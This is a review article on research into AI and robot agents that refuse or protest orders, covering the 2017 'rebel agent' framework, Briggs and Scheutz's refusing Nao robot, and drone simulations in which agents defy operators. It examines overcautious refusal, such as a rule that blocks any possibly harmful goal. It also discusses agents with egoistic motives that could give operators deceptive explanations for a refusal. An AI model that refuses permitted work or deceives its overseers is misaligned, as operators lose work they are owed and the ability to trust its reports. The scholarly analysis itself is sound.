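# "Social Attitudes of AI Rebellion: A Framework" (Coman, Johnson, Briggs and Aha, 2017)

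## Research on robots and agents that refuse, before 2017

Alexandra Coman, Benjamin Johnson, Gordon Briggs and David Aha, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, presented *Social Attitudes of AI Rebellion: A Framework* in February 2017 at a workshop of the annual AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They argued that AI agents should sometimes object to or refuse what people tell them to do, and offered a framework for classifying and designing such "rebel agents". Coman had worked on game characters that refuse a player's orders, Briggs on robots that reject spoken commands, and Aha and Johnson on goal reasoning, the study of agents that can choose and change their own goals.

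In *The AI Rebellion*, a companion paper from the same month, Aha and Coman (2017) use "rebellion" to mean reluctance, protest, refusal or the rejection of tasks by an agent that normally cooperates with the person it rebels against. They believe agents with some of these abilities already existed, though their designers had not described them as rebels.

### Goal reasoning and the first rebel agents

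A conventional planning program is given a goal and searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve it. If the world changes, the program may search for another sequence, but it keeps the same goal. A goal reasoning agent can also change its goals by selecting among several, forming a new one or dropping one it already has. Aha helped develop an early version of this idea, goal-driven autonomy, in a naval strategy simulation in 2010. An agent of this type compares its observations with what it expected, looks for an explanation of any mismatch, and forms a new goal if the explanation warrants one.

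Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues (2018), in *The Ideal Rebellion*, describe a robot helping a person carry a large package through a warehouse. The person is walking backwards, and the robot detects an obstacle behind them. A program that could only pursue the robot's current goal of delivering the package might well keep pushing. A goal reasoning agent can set the delivery aside and adopt the goal of making the person aware of the obstacle, so it stops and warns them.

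An agent that stops when a person wants a package to keep moving is refusing in a small way. If an agent can weigh goals against each other, it can treat an order as one possible goal, which it may or may not adopt. But being able to drop a goal does not give the agent a reason to drop it, so Aha and Coman proposed studying rebellion as a separate process that designers could combine with goal reasoning.

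In a 2014 workshop paper, Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila, a planning researcher at Lehigh University, found one such reason in the need for believable characters in computer games. For example, a "lawful good" character (a moral type from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*) is hard to believe in if it steals an item without hesitation when the player orders it to. Coman and Muñoz-Avila borrowed the idea of a drama manager, a program that oversees an interactive story, to assess whether the player's command conflicts with the character's motivations, which they called a motivation discrepancy. If the conflict is serious enough, the agent may abandon the assigned goal and form another that protects its motivation. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, credit the 2014 paper with coining the term "rebel agents".

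In a scenario Coman and Muñoz-Avila sketched a year later, an agent on its way to an assigned location passes a box that it associates with something bad. Its simulated mood drops, which makes it focus on details, and it notices some traffic cones of a similar colour. The cones match a stored memory of a collision, its mood drops again, and it crosses its threshold for rebelling. Human users would supply the associations by telling the agent how to feel about what it saw. The agent's reasons need not be good, as long as a player finds them plausible. Coman and Muñoz-Avila also saw a more practical use for such agents in joint work where the agent has information that its human partner lacks.

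### Five conditions for accepting an order

Robotics research on refusal grew out of work on language. Robots that took spoken orders could generally refuse one only because they did not know how to carry it out or were unable to. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) set out to cover people's other reasons for refusing, including moral ones. Scheutz directed the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, where Briggs earned his doctorate.

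They began with a distinction from the theory of conversation, between understanding a proposal and accepting it. A listener can understand perfectly well that "Could you deliver the package?" is a request and still turn it down. For a robot to accept, certain "felicity conditions" have to hold. Linguists use the term for the circumstances that a speech act such as an order needs in order to succeed. Briggs and Scheutz listed five:

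1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to carry out the order?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to, both at this moment and in general?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do so now, or does something else come first?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Normative permissibility: would the action break any norm?

Few people would object to a robot that refuses because it lacks the knowledge, capacity or time. People disagree more about refusals based on role or permissibility, and Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later defended both with examples in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*. A robot that didn't understand roles would follow any stranger who asked it to, and one that didn't understand property might pull a board off the neighbour's fence when a contractor asked for one more plank.

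Briggs and Scheutz wrote the conditions of role and permissibility as logical rules in DIARC/ADE, a software architecture that connects a robot's speech, stored beliefs and actions. The central rule is:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

An agent α adopts φ as a goal if it is obligated to bring φ about and is not permitted to leave φ undone.

The robot's obligations come from people's social roles, and a single role is enough to create one. If a supervisor wants the robot to pursue a goal, it is obliged to do so unless the goal belongs to a class reserved for administrators. It is obliged to pursue goals in that class if an administrator wants it to. Under these two rules, someone with neither role creates no obligation, and in one demonstration the robot refused a command for that reason.

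Permission to refuse rests on one principle: if a goal is unsafe, any agent may leave it undone. The definition of "unsafe" is very broad:

∃α : hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(α))) ⇒ unsafe(φ)

A goal is unsafe if it might harm any agent, including the robot itself. Further rules have to specify which actions might do harm in which situations. For their demonstration, Briggs and Scheutz wrote a rule about ledges, under which moving forward one metre may harm the robot if there is no support ahead, unless the robot knows of an exception.

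The safety principle only permits the robot to refuse a goal, but the central rule lets the robot adopt a goal only when it is not permitted to refuse it. Together, the two rules make the robot refuse every goal it is permitted to refuse.

When someone speaks to the robot, the system makes four checks in order. It checks whether the utterance is an order to the robot, whether the robot knows how to carry it out, and whether the rules above yield a goal. If they do, the system passes the goal to a goal manager, which runs the action and reports whether it failed. If any check after the first fails, the robot refuses and gives an explanation specific to the cause if the system has one. Briggs and Scheutz had written by hand the procedure for explaining why the rules rejected a goal, and they wanted a more general one.

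### The robot at the ledge

In the best-known demonstration, a person gave commands to a Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall with cameras and sonar sensors, on a tabletop. The robot sat down and stood up when told to. The person then told it to walk forward, towards the edge of the table.

At this point the robot had no stored belief about any danger. The person had the authority to give the order and no rule gave grounds to reject it, so the goal passed to the goal manager. But the walking script begins with a sonar reading, which showed no surface in front of the robot. The goal manager marked the goal as failed and recorded the reason, and the robot replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The refusal came from the walking action's own safety check, before the rule about unsafe goals had played any part. Of the five conditions, it is closest to capacity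 or timing.

When the person repeated the order, the robot now believed that the support was missing, so the ledge rule applied. Walking forward might harm the robot, which made the goal unsafe, and the robot was therefore permitted to refuse. It answered, "But, it is unsafe." This time the order failed the condition of normative permissibility, and the goal never reached the goal manager.

Then the person said, "I will catch you." The robot said okay, and at the next command it walked off the table into the person's hands. The ledge rule allows exceptions, and as Boggs and colleagues describe it, the promise counted as one. With that exception, the system could no longer derive that walking forward might do harm. The goal was no longer unsafe, so the robot no longer had permission to refuse, and it obeyed because of the person's authority. The sonar would presumably still have found no support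 ahead, and Briggs and Scheutz do not explain in their published account why the check that stopped the first attempt did not stop the last one.

The bigger weakness is that the robot took the promise as true. The published rules don't test whether the speaker can catch the robot or intends to. In a companion demonstration with the same weakness, the robot refuses to walk into an obstacle until the person tells it that the obstacle is not solid. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledged the problem in their Scientific American article *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, where they called their robot "credulous" and noted that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall.

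Before the promise, however, the mechanism is too strict. The definition of "unsafe" does not account for how likely or how bad a harm would be, what the action would achieve, or what would be lost by refusing. A robot with these rules would refuse to fetch help for an injured person if doing so risked a scratch. This is the main criticism made by Boggs and colleagues. They argue that many goals have both good and bad effects, and that in many situations there may be no achievable goal without some bad effect. An agent that refuses at any prospect of harm can therefore do worse overall than one that weighs the good effects against the bad.

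Briggs and Scheutz presented this as a proof of concept. They had videos of the interactions and planned proper tests, including simulated dialogues for online raters to judge, but they had not measured how well the mechanism worked across a range of orders.

### The public case for refusal

IEEE Spectrum, in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, pointed out that the ledge demonstration reverses the priority of two of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. In Asimov's stories, a robot must obey human orders unless they would harm a human, and must protect itself only where that does not conflict with obedience. The Nao put its own safety ahead of the order. In a Scientific American article published online in October 2016 and in print the following January, Briggs and Scheutz cited Asimov in their support, since even he had allowed exceptions to obedience. His exception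 covers orders that endanger people, but the order to the Nao endangered only the robot, so Asimov's laws would have required it to obey.

Their main argument did not depend on Asimov. They considered superintelligent machines the least pressing worry for now, and saw a nearer danger in a machine with rudimentary language abilities that harms people or property by accident. They thought the chief cause was the people giving the orders, who make mistakes, stop paying attention or sometimes set out to deceive. A robot that always obeys will carry out their orders even then. They offered three imagined cases, each of which can be checked against the 2015 rules.

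In one example, a distracted owner tells a household robot to pour the olive oil, thinking the robot has already reached the dining table. The robot is still in the kitchen and pours the oil onto a hot stove. The owner has authority and the robot knows how to pour, so only the permissibility condition could prevent the fire, and only if someone had already written a rule about oil and hot surfaces. In another, a prankster orders a care robot to buy a pizza while the elderly woman it looks after is asleep on a park bench. The prankster has no role that obliges the robot to obey, so the obligation rules keep it with her, provided that it can tell who is speaking.

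In the last case, which is harder, a man late for work tells his self-driving car to speed up on an icy road, and the car obeys and crashes. The 2015 rules would certainly block the order to speed up, because someone might come to harm. But someone might come to harm at any speed on black ice, so a car that applied the rule consistently would never set off in those conditions. The car needs a way to compare risks, which the rules don't provide.

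The cases are invented, but the claim about inattention has some experimental support. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Gartenberg, Breslow, McCurry and Trafton in which people controlled several drones at once. The operators frequently failed to reroute drones flying over airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted, partly because they had other tasks. Such lapses are a reason to want an agent that will object. The study is not evidence about malicious orders, which the credulous robot handled worst.

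Other researchers had worked separately on machines that refuse or object. In *The Design and Evaluation of a Cooperative Handheld Robot*, Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas (2015) built a hand-held tool for laying tiles in a set pattern, which will not release a tile in the wrong place. Aha and Coman list it alongside the work of Briggs and Scheutz, and they add two projects in which the machine objects to what a person is doing. Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton had proposed in 2011 that a robot should model what its human teammate is thinking to decide whether to point out a departure from the expected course. Borenstein and Arkin had explored robots that nudge people towards more ethical behaviour. Each group used its own terms, and Aha and Coman knew of no general formal framework that covered all this work.

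## The 2017 paper and its framework

The paper was presented on 4 February 2017 in San Francisco, at AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society*. It was third on the programme, after a talk on teaching ethics to AI practitioners and one titled "An Argument Against Artificial Intelligence". Later that day, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell spoke about a machine's off switch.

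The paper's argument starts from human protest, which can do good and may sometimes even be a duty. When the rebel is an AI, people mostly expect danger and destruction. Coman and her co-authors thought AI rebellion could bring benefits similar to those of human protest, and they meant their framework to help weigh those benefits against the risks. The "attitudes" in the title are stances that one agent takes towards another, such as objection and protest, rather than opinions collected in a survey.

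That argument comes from the workshop paper, but the details of the framework come from its companion paper. There, Aha and Coman presented what they called an initial version of the framework and set out its dimensions, stages and factors.

### A rebel called Cara

Aha and Coman begin with seven episodes in the life of someone called Cara. As a small child, she angrily says no to her parents. As a student acting in a film, she argues with the director about how to deliver her lines. At college, she takes part in a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment and disagrees with the rest of the group when they give an obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines. Early in her career, she says she would rather not take a new post because she would learn little from it. As an established engineer, she refuses to continue with a project unless her supervisor delays the release, because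 a flaw in the product could kill people. She turns down a task that would put too much strain on her long-time teammates. Finally, she leads a campaign for the rights of her own social group.

Aha and Coman then ask what happens if "Cara" stands for "Collaborative Autonomous Rebel Agent". They expect readers to forget the engineer and picture a violent uprising of superintelligent robots. They think any member of a team, whether human or machine, should resist something that undermines safety, ethics or solidarity.

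The seven stories effectively counter the assumption that a machine's refusal must be sinister. But Cara is sympathetic in all of them and nearly always right. Anyone thinking of building such an agent would also want to know how often it would refuse wrongly, and stories about defensible refusals don't provide that information.

Aha and Coman use the term "Interactor" for the person or machine that an agent rebels against, such as a commander, an operator or a teammate. The agent shares at least some of the Interactor's goals and may never have reason to rebel.

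### Three dimensions

The framework classifies a rebellion by how the agent expresses it, whose behaviour it concerns and who starts the interaction.

Expression can be explicit, like the child's anger, or implicit. In the Asch experiment, Cara protests only by giving a different answer. She never criticises the group or refuses it anything.

A rebellion is inward-oriented if it concerns the agent's own behaviour and outward-oriented if the agent objects to what the Interactor is doing. It is reactive if the Interactor began the exchange, usually with a request, and proactive if the agent did. Aha and Coman took names for two of the resulting combinations from research on social influence:

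| | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Inward-oriented** | Non-compliance: Cara refuses her parents' request | Non-conformity: Cara declines to go along with the group's wrong answer |
| **Outward-oriented** | No special name | No special name: a robot points out that a teammate has departed from the expected course |

Some cases fit the scheme badly. Aha and Coman classify the engineer's stand as proactive but do not say whether it is inward- or outward-oriented. She is withholding her own work, which is inward-oriented, to change her supervisor's decision, which is outward-oriented. A designer who had to choose one label would leave out either her refusal to work or its purpose.

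Boggs and colleagues also read the categories differently, describing implicit rebellion as disagreement that stays inside the agent. In the companion paper, implicit rebellion is visible to others, since the whole group hears Cara's answer. The difference matters for safety because an operator can respond to a disagreement the agent expresses but not to one it keeps to itself.

The meaning of "proactive" has also changed. In *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) use the revised framework that Coman and Aha (2018) published as *AI Rebel Agents*. They describe intelligent disobedience, such as a guide dog's refusal to cross when it is dangerous, as proactive. Under the 2017 definition, a guide dog that ignores the command "go" is reactive, because its handler spoke first.

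### From watching to following through

Aha and Coman divide a rebellion into four stages. In pre-rebellion, the agent observes changes that affect its motivation. Cara, for example, learns her teammates' limits over a long collaboration before she turns down a task on their behalf. The agent can also use this time to work out how to phrase a refusal without damaging the relationship.

In deliberation, the agent decides whether to rebel or, if it is already rebelling, whether to stop. Deliberation can therefore take place during pre-rebellion or the next stage, execution.

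Execution starts with a trigger, which Aha and Coman leave designers to choose. In their brief example, the agent rebels once its "discontent" rises above five. A single observation might be enough, or the agent might check a set of conditions, as Aha and Coman note that Briggs and Scheutz's robot did. The agent might respond to current conditions or to a prediction, perhaps with simulated hope or fear about the future. It can then refuse in words, by other signals or physically, like the hand-held tiling tool that resists a wrong movement.

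Post-rebellion is the agent's response to the Interactor's reaction. The agent may give way or repeat its objection. In experiments by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, for example, a robot protested against a task with increasing intensity. The agent may also have to repair the relationship. Aha and Coman compare the whole sequence to negotiation specialist William Ury's advice on saying no, which is to prepare the refusal, deliver it and follow through. They note that stages can overlap or be missing.

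The stages specify when an agent decides, but give a designer very little guidance on how it should decide. Boggs and colleagues built a drone whose "deliberation" consists of rolling a weighted die, and it still fits the framework. Mirsky and Stone similarly point out that the revised version does not specify what objectives a robot has to consider before it rebels. In their own account, the robot has to identify the general objectives of its setting, including safety, and what its handler wants at that moment. It also has to recognise the handler's plan and check whether the command is consistent with all of this.

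### Reasons to rebel, and trust

The framework separates motivating factors, which give the agent its main reason to rebel, from supporting factors, which help it decide whether and how to act on that reason. One example of a supporting factor, from research on human protest, is efficacy, a person's expectation that protesting will work. Someone convinced that a decision is unjust may still keep quiet because they expect nobody to listen. Emotion can be either kind of factor. Anger might drive an agent to rebel, while an agent that estimates its operator's mood might decide to wait.

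Aha and Coman trace most rebellions to a difference in information between the agent and the Interactor. The agent may have noticed a fact that the Interactor has not, or it may have private information, such as its own motivation or its memory of how teammates coped with earlier tasks.

Aha and Coman expect motivating factors to vary with an AI agent's design and purpose, because AI agents don't share a broadly similar mental architecture as people do. Their examples follow Cara's life. An agent might refuse for safety or ethical reasons, or to protect its team. A game character might refuse because obeying would make it unconvincing. An agent that learns continually might object to a task that doesn't suit its strengths or teach it anything, which they call self-actualisation. On social justice, they concede that a machine protesting on behalf of oppressed machines could be "problematic",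 so they suggest that an agent might instead support a human group, possibly a minority, whose rights need defending.

Trust can be a reason for rebelling or affect how the rebellion is carried out, and rebellion in turn changes trust. A refusal strains trust, but trust can recover and even grow, depending on what caused the refusal and how both sides behave afterwards. Cara's colleagues might trust her more as an expert after she has delayed the unsafe release. Aha and Coman suggested this possibility but did not test it. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) later found some support for it in people's ratings of imaginary warehouse robots.

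### Unmanned vehicles and artificial artists

"Social Attitudes of AI Rebellion: A Framework" applies its framework to military unmanned vehicles and computational social creativity. Unmanned vehicles suit the framework well because their operators have authority over them but are often far away and may have less information about the vehicles' surroundings than the vehicles do.

In a hypothetical example, an operator supervising several drones orders one to drop a heavy supply crate in a field. The operator's map, which is ten minutes old, shows the field empty, but the drone's camera shows people standing in it. The drone keeps the crate, reports the people and proposes a nearby clearing instead.

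The refusal is explicit because the drone states it openly. It is inward-oriented because it concerns the drone's own action, and reactive because the order came first, which makes it non-compliance. If the drone had instead noticed the operator about to send a different drone to the same field and objected without being asked, its rebellion would have been outward-oriented and proactive.

During pre-rebellion, the drone compares its camera images with the map and prepares the alternative. In deliberation, its motivating factor is a rule against endangering people on the ground. Its supporting factors are that the operator is within radio contact and there is time to wait for an answer, so an objection has a good chance of working. During execution, the drone holds on to the crate and sends the message.

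Suppose the operator replies that the people are the team waiting for the supplies, and that they have been told to stand clear. The drone is now in the post-rebellion stage and has to decide how much to trust the reply. The framework includes this decision but gives no rule for making it. The operator may well know something the drone does not. But if the drone accepts the reply on trust, as the Nao robot at the table's edge accepted a promise, it might drop a crate on someone. The drone could look again to see whether the people have moved.

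Computational social creativity is the study of computer models of creativity in which social interaction is central (Saunders and Bown, *Computational Social Creativity*, 2015). *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation* (2021) describes one such model, a society of agents that make artefacts. Each agent starts from existing work and tries to produce something new that is still familiar enough to understand. Agents also judge each other's work, and a judgement changes how the judged agent creates only if that agent wants to comply.

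This leaves plenty of room for rebellion in the framework's sense, even though nobody is in command or in physical danger. An agent that rejects a request to change its work is non-compliant. One that keeps its own style while the rest of the group drifts towards another is non-conforming, and one that attacks the group's standards is rebelling outwardly.

The drone's refusal to release its crate is useful only if there was a good reason for it. But in a creative society, some refusals might be useful even when the critics were right, because if every member followed every judgement, they could all end up making the same thing.

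### Protest by an agent with designed motives

Cara's campaign for her social group matters partly because her own rights are at stake. It is much less clear what is at stake for an agent whose motives came from a designer. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, for instance, build agents that refuse tasks because of directives from their designer. Such an agent puts its designer's instructions above its user's, which looks more like an employee applying head office's policy to a difficult customer than like protest. Any duty to refuse would seem to fall on the designer.

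A defender of the analogy could reply that people don't choose all their motives either. Cara's training may have taught her to care about safety, and nobody would think less of her refusal for that. This reply seems right when the refusal benefits someone else. The users of a dangerous product are just as safe whether an engineer or a program objects, and the same holds for overstrained teammates or a group about to settle on a wrong answer.

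The reply is weaker where protest is supposed to benefit the protester. A child who says no is developing an identity, and an employee who turns down a dull post is looking after her own future. An agent's refusal cannot benefit it in that way unless it has interests of its own. Self-actualisation might still make sense as an engineering goal, since an agent that learns more may be more useful later, but then the benefit goes to its users. Supporting a human group avoids this problem because the people in the group have rights at stake, but a designer would then be deciding which side the machine takes in a political dispute.

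Aha and Coman recognize part of the problem. They admit that all seven episodes assume "a certain anthropomorphism", with an agent that takes part in human-like social relationships. They ask what protest in support of identity development would mean for an AI, and they propose also studying forms of rebellion that do not imitate people's.

The practical case for refusal does not depend on the analogy. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, start from nearly the opposite premise, that machines, unlike people, exist to do our bidding. They still conclude that a machine that always does what it is asked would be less useful and possibly unsafe. In one of their examples, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross on a green light while a driver is running the red. The robot should stay where it is to protect its owner, whether or not it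 has any standing as a protester.

Another objection is that true disobedience requires some understanding of the command. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) argue this in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, and Briggs also co-wrote the workshop paper. They warn that confusing disobedience with behaviour that merely fails to conform could be hazardous. By that standard, the hand-held tiling tool probably does not disobey anyone, since it only checks a tile's position.

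Aha and Coman, by contrast, saw an advantage in agents that seem to have minds. They believed that an agent that asserts itself convincingly encourages people to treat it as rational, with beliefs, desires and goals, and they cited experiments in which people did better on shared tasks when they saw a machine this way. But if the refusal came from a position check, the same impression could lead people to rely on judgement the machine doesn't have.

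### Is "rebellion" the right word?

Aha and Coman anticipated the complaint that "rebellion" is "too strong and restrictive" for some of Cara's episodes. They replied that they were using it as an "umbrella term" for everything from reluctance to outright refusal. This deals with the word being too strong, but it also makes the term very broad.

On Mirsky and Stone's reading, the framework had become broad enough by the 2018 revision to cover a robot that disobeys by accident because it misunderstood a command, and one that merely criticises. It also covers agents with motives of their own, which may overlap with the handler's, be unrelated to them or work against them. A robot guide might make a detour for fuel so that it can work longer, or use its sensors to gather research data for somebody else. Intelligent disobedience includes only motives that serve the handler, and a blind person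 would not want a guide whose motives worked against their own.

The framework's breadth helped bring together research that had used separate terms. It is less useful for deciding what to build, because someone could sensibly want a drone that holds its crate and still object to a machine that campaigns for a cause. Calling both rebels, as the framework does, does not make an argument for one apply to the other.

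Later researchers have tended to use narrower terms. Slavkovik and colleagues prefer "non-compliance", meaning the refusal of an explicit command. This excludes unprompted protest but includes refusals unrelated to the agent's motives, such as when a robot cannot fetch a sandwich because its battery is flat. Aha and Coman assumed that a rebel would explain itself "when possible and appropriate". Slavkovik and colleagues are stricter, and consider it meaningless to build machines that can refuse but cannot justify the refusal.

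In 2025, Briggs and Wasylyshyn used "constructive disobedience" to describe an agent disobeying in order to follow a higher rule or norm, or to do what it thinks the other person really intends. The term sounds less threatening than "rebellion", but it implies approval. A robot that refuses a sound order because it has misread the situation may also be trying to follow a higher rule, and the person waiting for it to act probably wouldn't call the refusal constructive.

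## Rebel agents built and tested since 2017

### The revised framework

Coman and Aha published their revised framework in *AI Magazine* in September 2018. It covers the original three dimensions, and also whether the designer intended the agent to be able to rebel and whether the agent's motives are altruistic or egoistic. A drone that refuses to drop a crate has an altruistic motive if it does so because there are people below, and an egoistic one if it does so to save its battery for a survey of its own, although the operator sees the same refusal in both cases.

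Because saying no has social consequences among people, Coman and Aha also discussed social awareness and an ability they called "counternarrative intelligence". An agent with this ability can produce and use alternative narratives to support, express or justify its rebellion. If the operator believes that the field is empty and the drop is routine, the drone's counternarrative might be that people have walked into the field since the operator's map was made. Coman and Aha recognised that an agent could use such narratives "either sincerely or deceptively".

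The drone that is saving its battery could also report people in the field, and a distant operator might have no other information. It could then deceive the operator, much as a person could have deceived the Nao robot at the table's edge with a false promise. This would weaken one of the main safeguards on refusal, the agent's explanation. Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, in *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, call understandable explanations an important requirement for human-machine teams. But a false explanation can also be understandable, so the operator would need evidence too, such as the drone's camera images.

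*Computational Models of Rebel Agent Behavior for Interactive Narrative* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Aha) defines betrayal, revenge and justice for characters in interactive stories, where deceit can be useful. In its example, the player controls a prison warden who promises to help a prisoner, Smith, get a trial. Smith embezzles money for the warden in return, but the warden then denies him the trial. This counts as betrayal because the two had a shared plan and the warden's action makes Smith's goal unachievable. Smith then drops that goal and adopts a new one, either taking revenge by putting errors into the warden's accounts or seeking justice by reporting the scheme to the tax authorities.

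Amos-Binks and colleagues class all three behaviours as explicit rebellion. That label fits the report to the authorities better than the accounting errors, which presumably work only while the warden doesn't notice them. They proposed testing whether readers understand the characters' intentions, but did not run the test.

### Drones and endangered plants

Boggs and colleagues measured how refusal affects the outcome of a task. In their simulation, an operator knows where invasive plants are growing and sends drones to spray them with herbicide. Each spray kills every plant within one square of the drone, and the drones are programmed to protect endangered species.

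If a drone detects an endangered plant within range, it tells the operator why it objects to the order and suggests other goals if it can find any. The operator can choose one of these or insist on the original order. If the operator insists, the drone decides whether to comply or drop the goal. A drone can also warn another drone about an endangered plant that the other has not seen.

The drones object every time they detect such a conflict, but what happens next is random and depends on two probabilities. The operator's "resolve" is the probability that it insists. The drone's "rebelliousness" is the probability that it gives in when the operator insists, so a higher value means a more compliant drone, contrary to what the name suggests. Boggs and colleagues use the word in its ordinary sense when they discuss mission scores, which makes it easy to mistake the results for their opposite.

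Boggs and colleagues ran the simulation on a 10×10 grid with five drones and one operator. Plants filled 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the squares, and the ratio of endangered to invasive plants was 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Resolve and rebelliousness each took five values from 0 to 1. They averaged three runs for each combination of settings.

More persistent drones saved more endangered plants but removed fewer invasive ones. The percentages of plants saved and removed each changed by about 20 points across the full range of rebelliousness, and by about 60 points across the full range of operator resolve.

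Boggs and colleagues suggest that the drone's setting matters less because it takes effect only after the operator has insisted. That can't be the whole explanation, because the operator's insistence also matters only if the drone gives in. If the operator insists with probability *r* and the drone gives in with probability *q*, the drone sprays after a single objection with probability *r* × *q*, so the two settings have equal weight. Repeated orders may explain the difference. An operator that accepts an objection never gives that drone the same goal again, but an operator may be able to repeat an order that a drone has defied, or give it to another drone. A determined operator would then have several chances to get a drone to comply.

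The best amount of refusal depended on how Boggs and colleagues scored the mission. Refusal helped when saving endangered plants counted double, hurt when removing invasive plants counted double, and made no difference when the two counted equally. As a rough illustration, suppose persistent drones save 20 points more of the endangered plants and remove 20 points fewer of the invasive ones. Persistence then gains 40 points and loses 20 if saving counts double, gains 20 and loses 40 if removal counts double, and breaks even if the weights are equal.

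Boggs and colleagues had expected to find an ideal rate of rebellion, but the trade-off was so even that the best drone either always persists or always gives in, depending on the weights. They concluded that a drone would need to estimate both its operator's resolve and the priorities of the mission. It could probably do even better by judging each order separately. The drones in the experiment persisted at random, with the same probability whether the spray would kill one endangered plant or five, so the experiment measures the effect of stubbornness more than of judgement.

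In *Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures*, Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux (2020) rebuilt the simulation and gave the agent a reason to refuse. Their agent has goals to remove every invasive plant and preserve every native one, and it expects achieved goals to stay achieved. After an action first violates this expectation, the agent checks whether pursuing any remaining goal would violate it again. If one would, the agent tells the human that it is rebelling and drops that goal.

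In one example, the agent has to remove two invasive plants and preserve three native ones. Its first spray kills one of each. It works out that spraying the other invasive plant would kill both remaining native plants, so it refuses, and finishes with three of its five goals achieved. An agent that never refuses removes both invasive plants but kills all three native ones, so it achieves only two goals.

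The rebel agent also achieved more goals overall in 2,000 scenarios on a 6×6 grid. But the comparison favours it, since the other agent ignores side effects and the score gives every goal equal weight. The rebel agent starts checking for the danger only after it has killed a native plant. Mohammad and colleagues described a way for agents to learn the effects of their actions, which might prevent some such mistakes, but they had not yet tested it.

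### Disobeying on someone's behalf

In the plant simulation, the drones and the operator have partly different goals. Refusal is easier to justify when the machine is pursuing the same goal as the person who gave the order. Mirsky and Stone studied this case by asking what a robot would need to replace a guide dog. In 2021 they compared their account of intelligent disobedience with Coman and Aha's revised framework.

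They give the example of a semi-autonomous wheelchair crossing a busy road. The chair should slow down or brake even while its user presses the accelerator, and even if there is no immediate danger. In another example, a smart cane directs its user to a different route because the chosen one is blocked. This makes the cane more useful, but a system that could refuse only unsafe orders would not do this, because nobody is at risk.

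Mirsky and Stone treat intelligent disobedience as a refinement, for assistive robots, of Coman and Aha's broader idea of rebellion. It is altruistic and proactive, and the designer deliberately makes it possible. Their account gives more detail on what happens before a refusal and ends with mediation between the robot and the user. Coman and Aha's framework covers more of what follows, including how the robot carries out its refusal and deals with the reaction. Mirsky and Stone recognise that an assistive robot needs this too, since a guide that changes the route has to do so in a way its user can understand and accept.

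The hardest part is knowing what the user wants. A person might choose a longer route because they enjoy it, and a robot that "corrects" the choice would have an altruistic motive but still be wrong. The comparison is conceptual, and Mirsky and Stone did not report testing how often a robot would make such mistakes.

Researchers continued this work in a series of workshops at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. Arnold and colleagues presented their paper on disobedience there in 2022. RaD-AI's workshop announcement, *Rebellion and Disobedience in AI* (2025), invited work on topics including goal reasoning and value alignment.

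### Directives and detours

In *R-HTN*, published in February 2026, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give agents built-in rules that take precedence over a user's orders. They call these rules directives. Each one is a true-or-false test on a state of the world:

δ : S → {True, False}

Here S is the set of possible states. The test returns "true" when a state violates the directive, for example because a drone is inside a hazard zone.

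The agents use hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which breaks a task into smaller tasks until each one is a single action. For example, the planner might turn "reach the brown square" into "move up" followed by "reach the brown square" from the new position. An agent carries out each move before planning the next, so it can respond if a hazard appears on its route.

Before each move, the agent tests the current state against all its directives. If it finds no violation, it predicts the state the move would produce and tests that too. If it finds a violation in either state, a "nonadaptive" agent stops and waits for a new order, while an "adaptive" agent calls a repair procedure that looks for another way to reach the goal.

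In the worked example, a drone is on its way to a pink square, and its task list is "down, then reach the pink square". There is a hazard zone directly below it. Moving up, left or right would keep it out of the zone, and the repair procedure selects the move that satisfies:

a* = argmin dist(a(s), g), for a in A(s)

A(s) is the set of available moves that violate no directive, a(s) is the state after a move, and g is the goal. Distance is the number of squares across plus the number up or down. Moving left brings the drone closest to the pink square, so the procedure replaces "down" with "left". The drone moves left and plans again from there.

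Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested the agents in a simulation based on one other researchers had built to study overloaded drone operators. Five drones started from the same square of a 20×20 grid with ten hazard zones, each covering four squares. The chance that a zone would move at each step ranged from 0 to 50 per cent. The team ran 100 episodes for each combination of probability and agent type, including a compliant agent that ignored the directives.

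| Agent | Response to a hazard zone | Goals reached, out of 5 | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Ignores it | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive | Stops | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | Looks for another way | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The adaptive drones missed some goals because a zone had settled on the destination or because a detour used up their energy.

They did much better than the nonadaptive drones with the same record on violations, which is good evidence that it helps to look for an alternative before giving up. The comparison with the compliant drones is less informative because the scoring made obedience likely to fail. Each drone had 38 energy points. An ordinary move used one point, but a move into, out of or within a hazard zone used 20, so entering and leaving a single zone took more than a drone's full supply. Unless the zone moved away in time, a compliant drone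 that entered one had little chance of getting much further.

The map's layout also helped the adaptive drones, because it always left gaps between the zones. A drone that looks only one move ahead could get into trouble where hazards can surround it or where it can't turn back. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say such settings would require planning further ahead.

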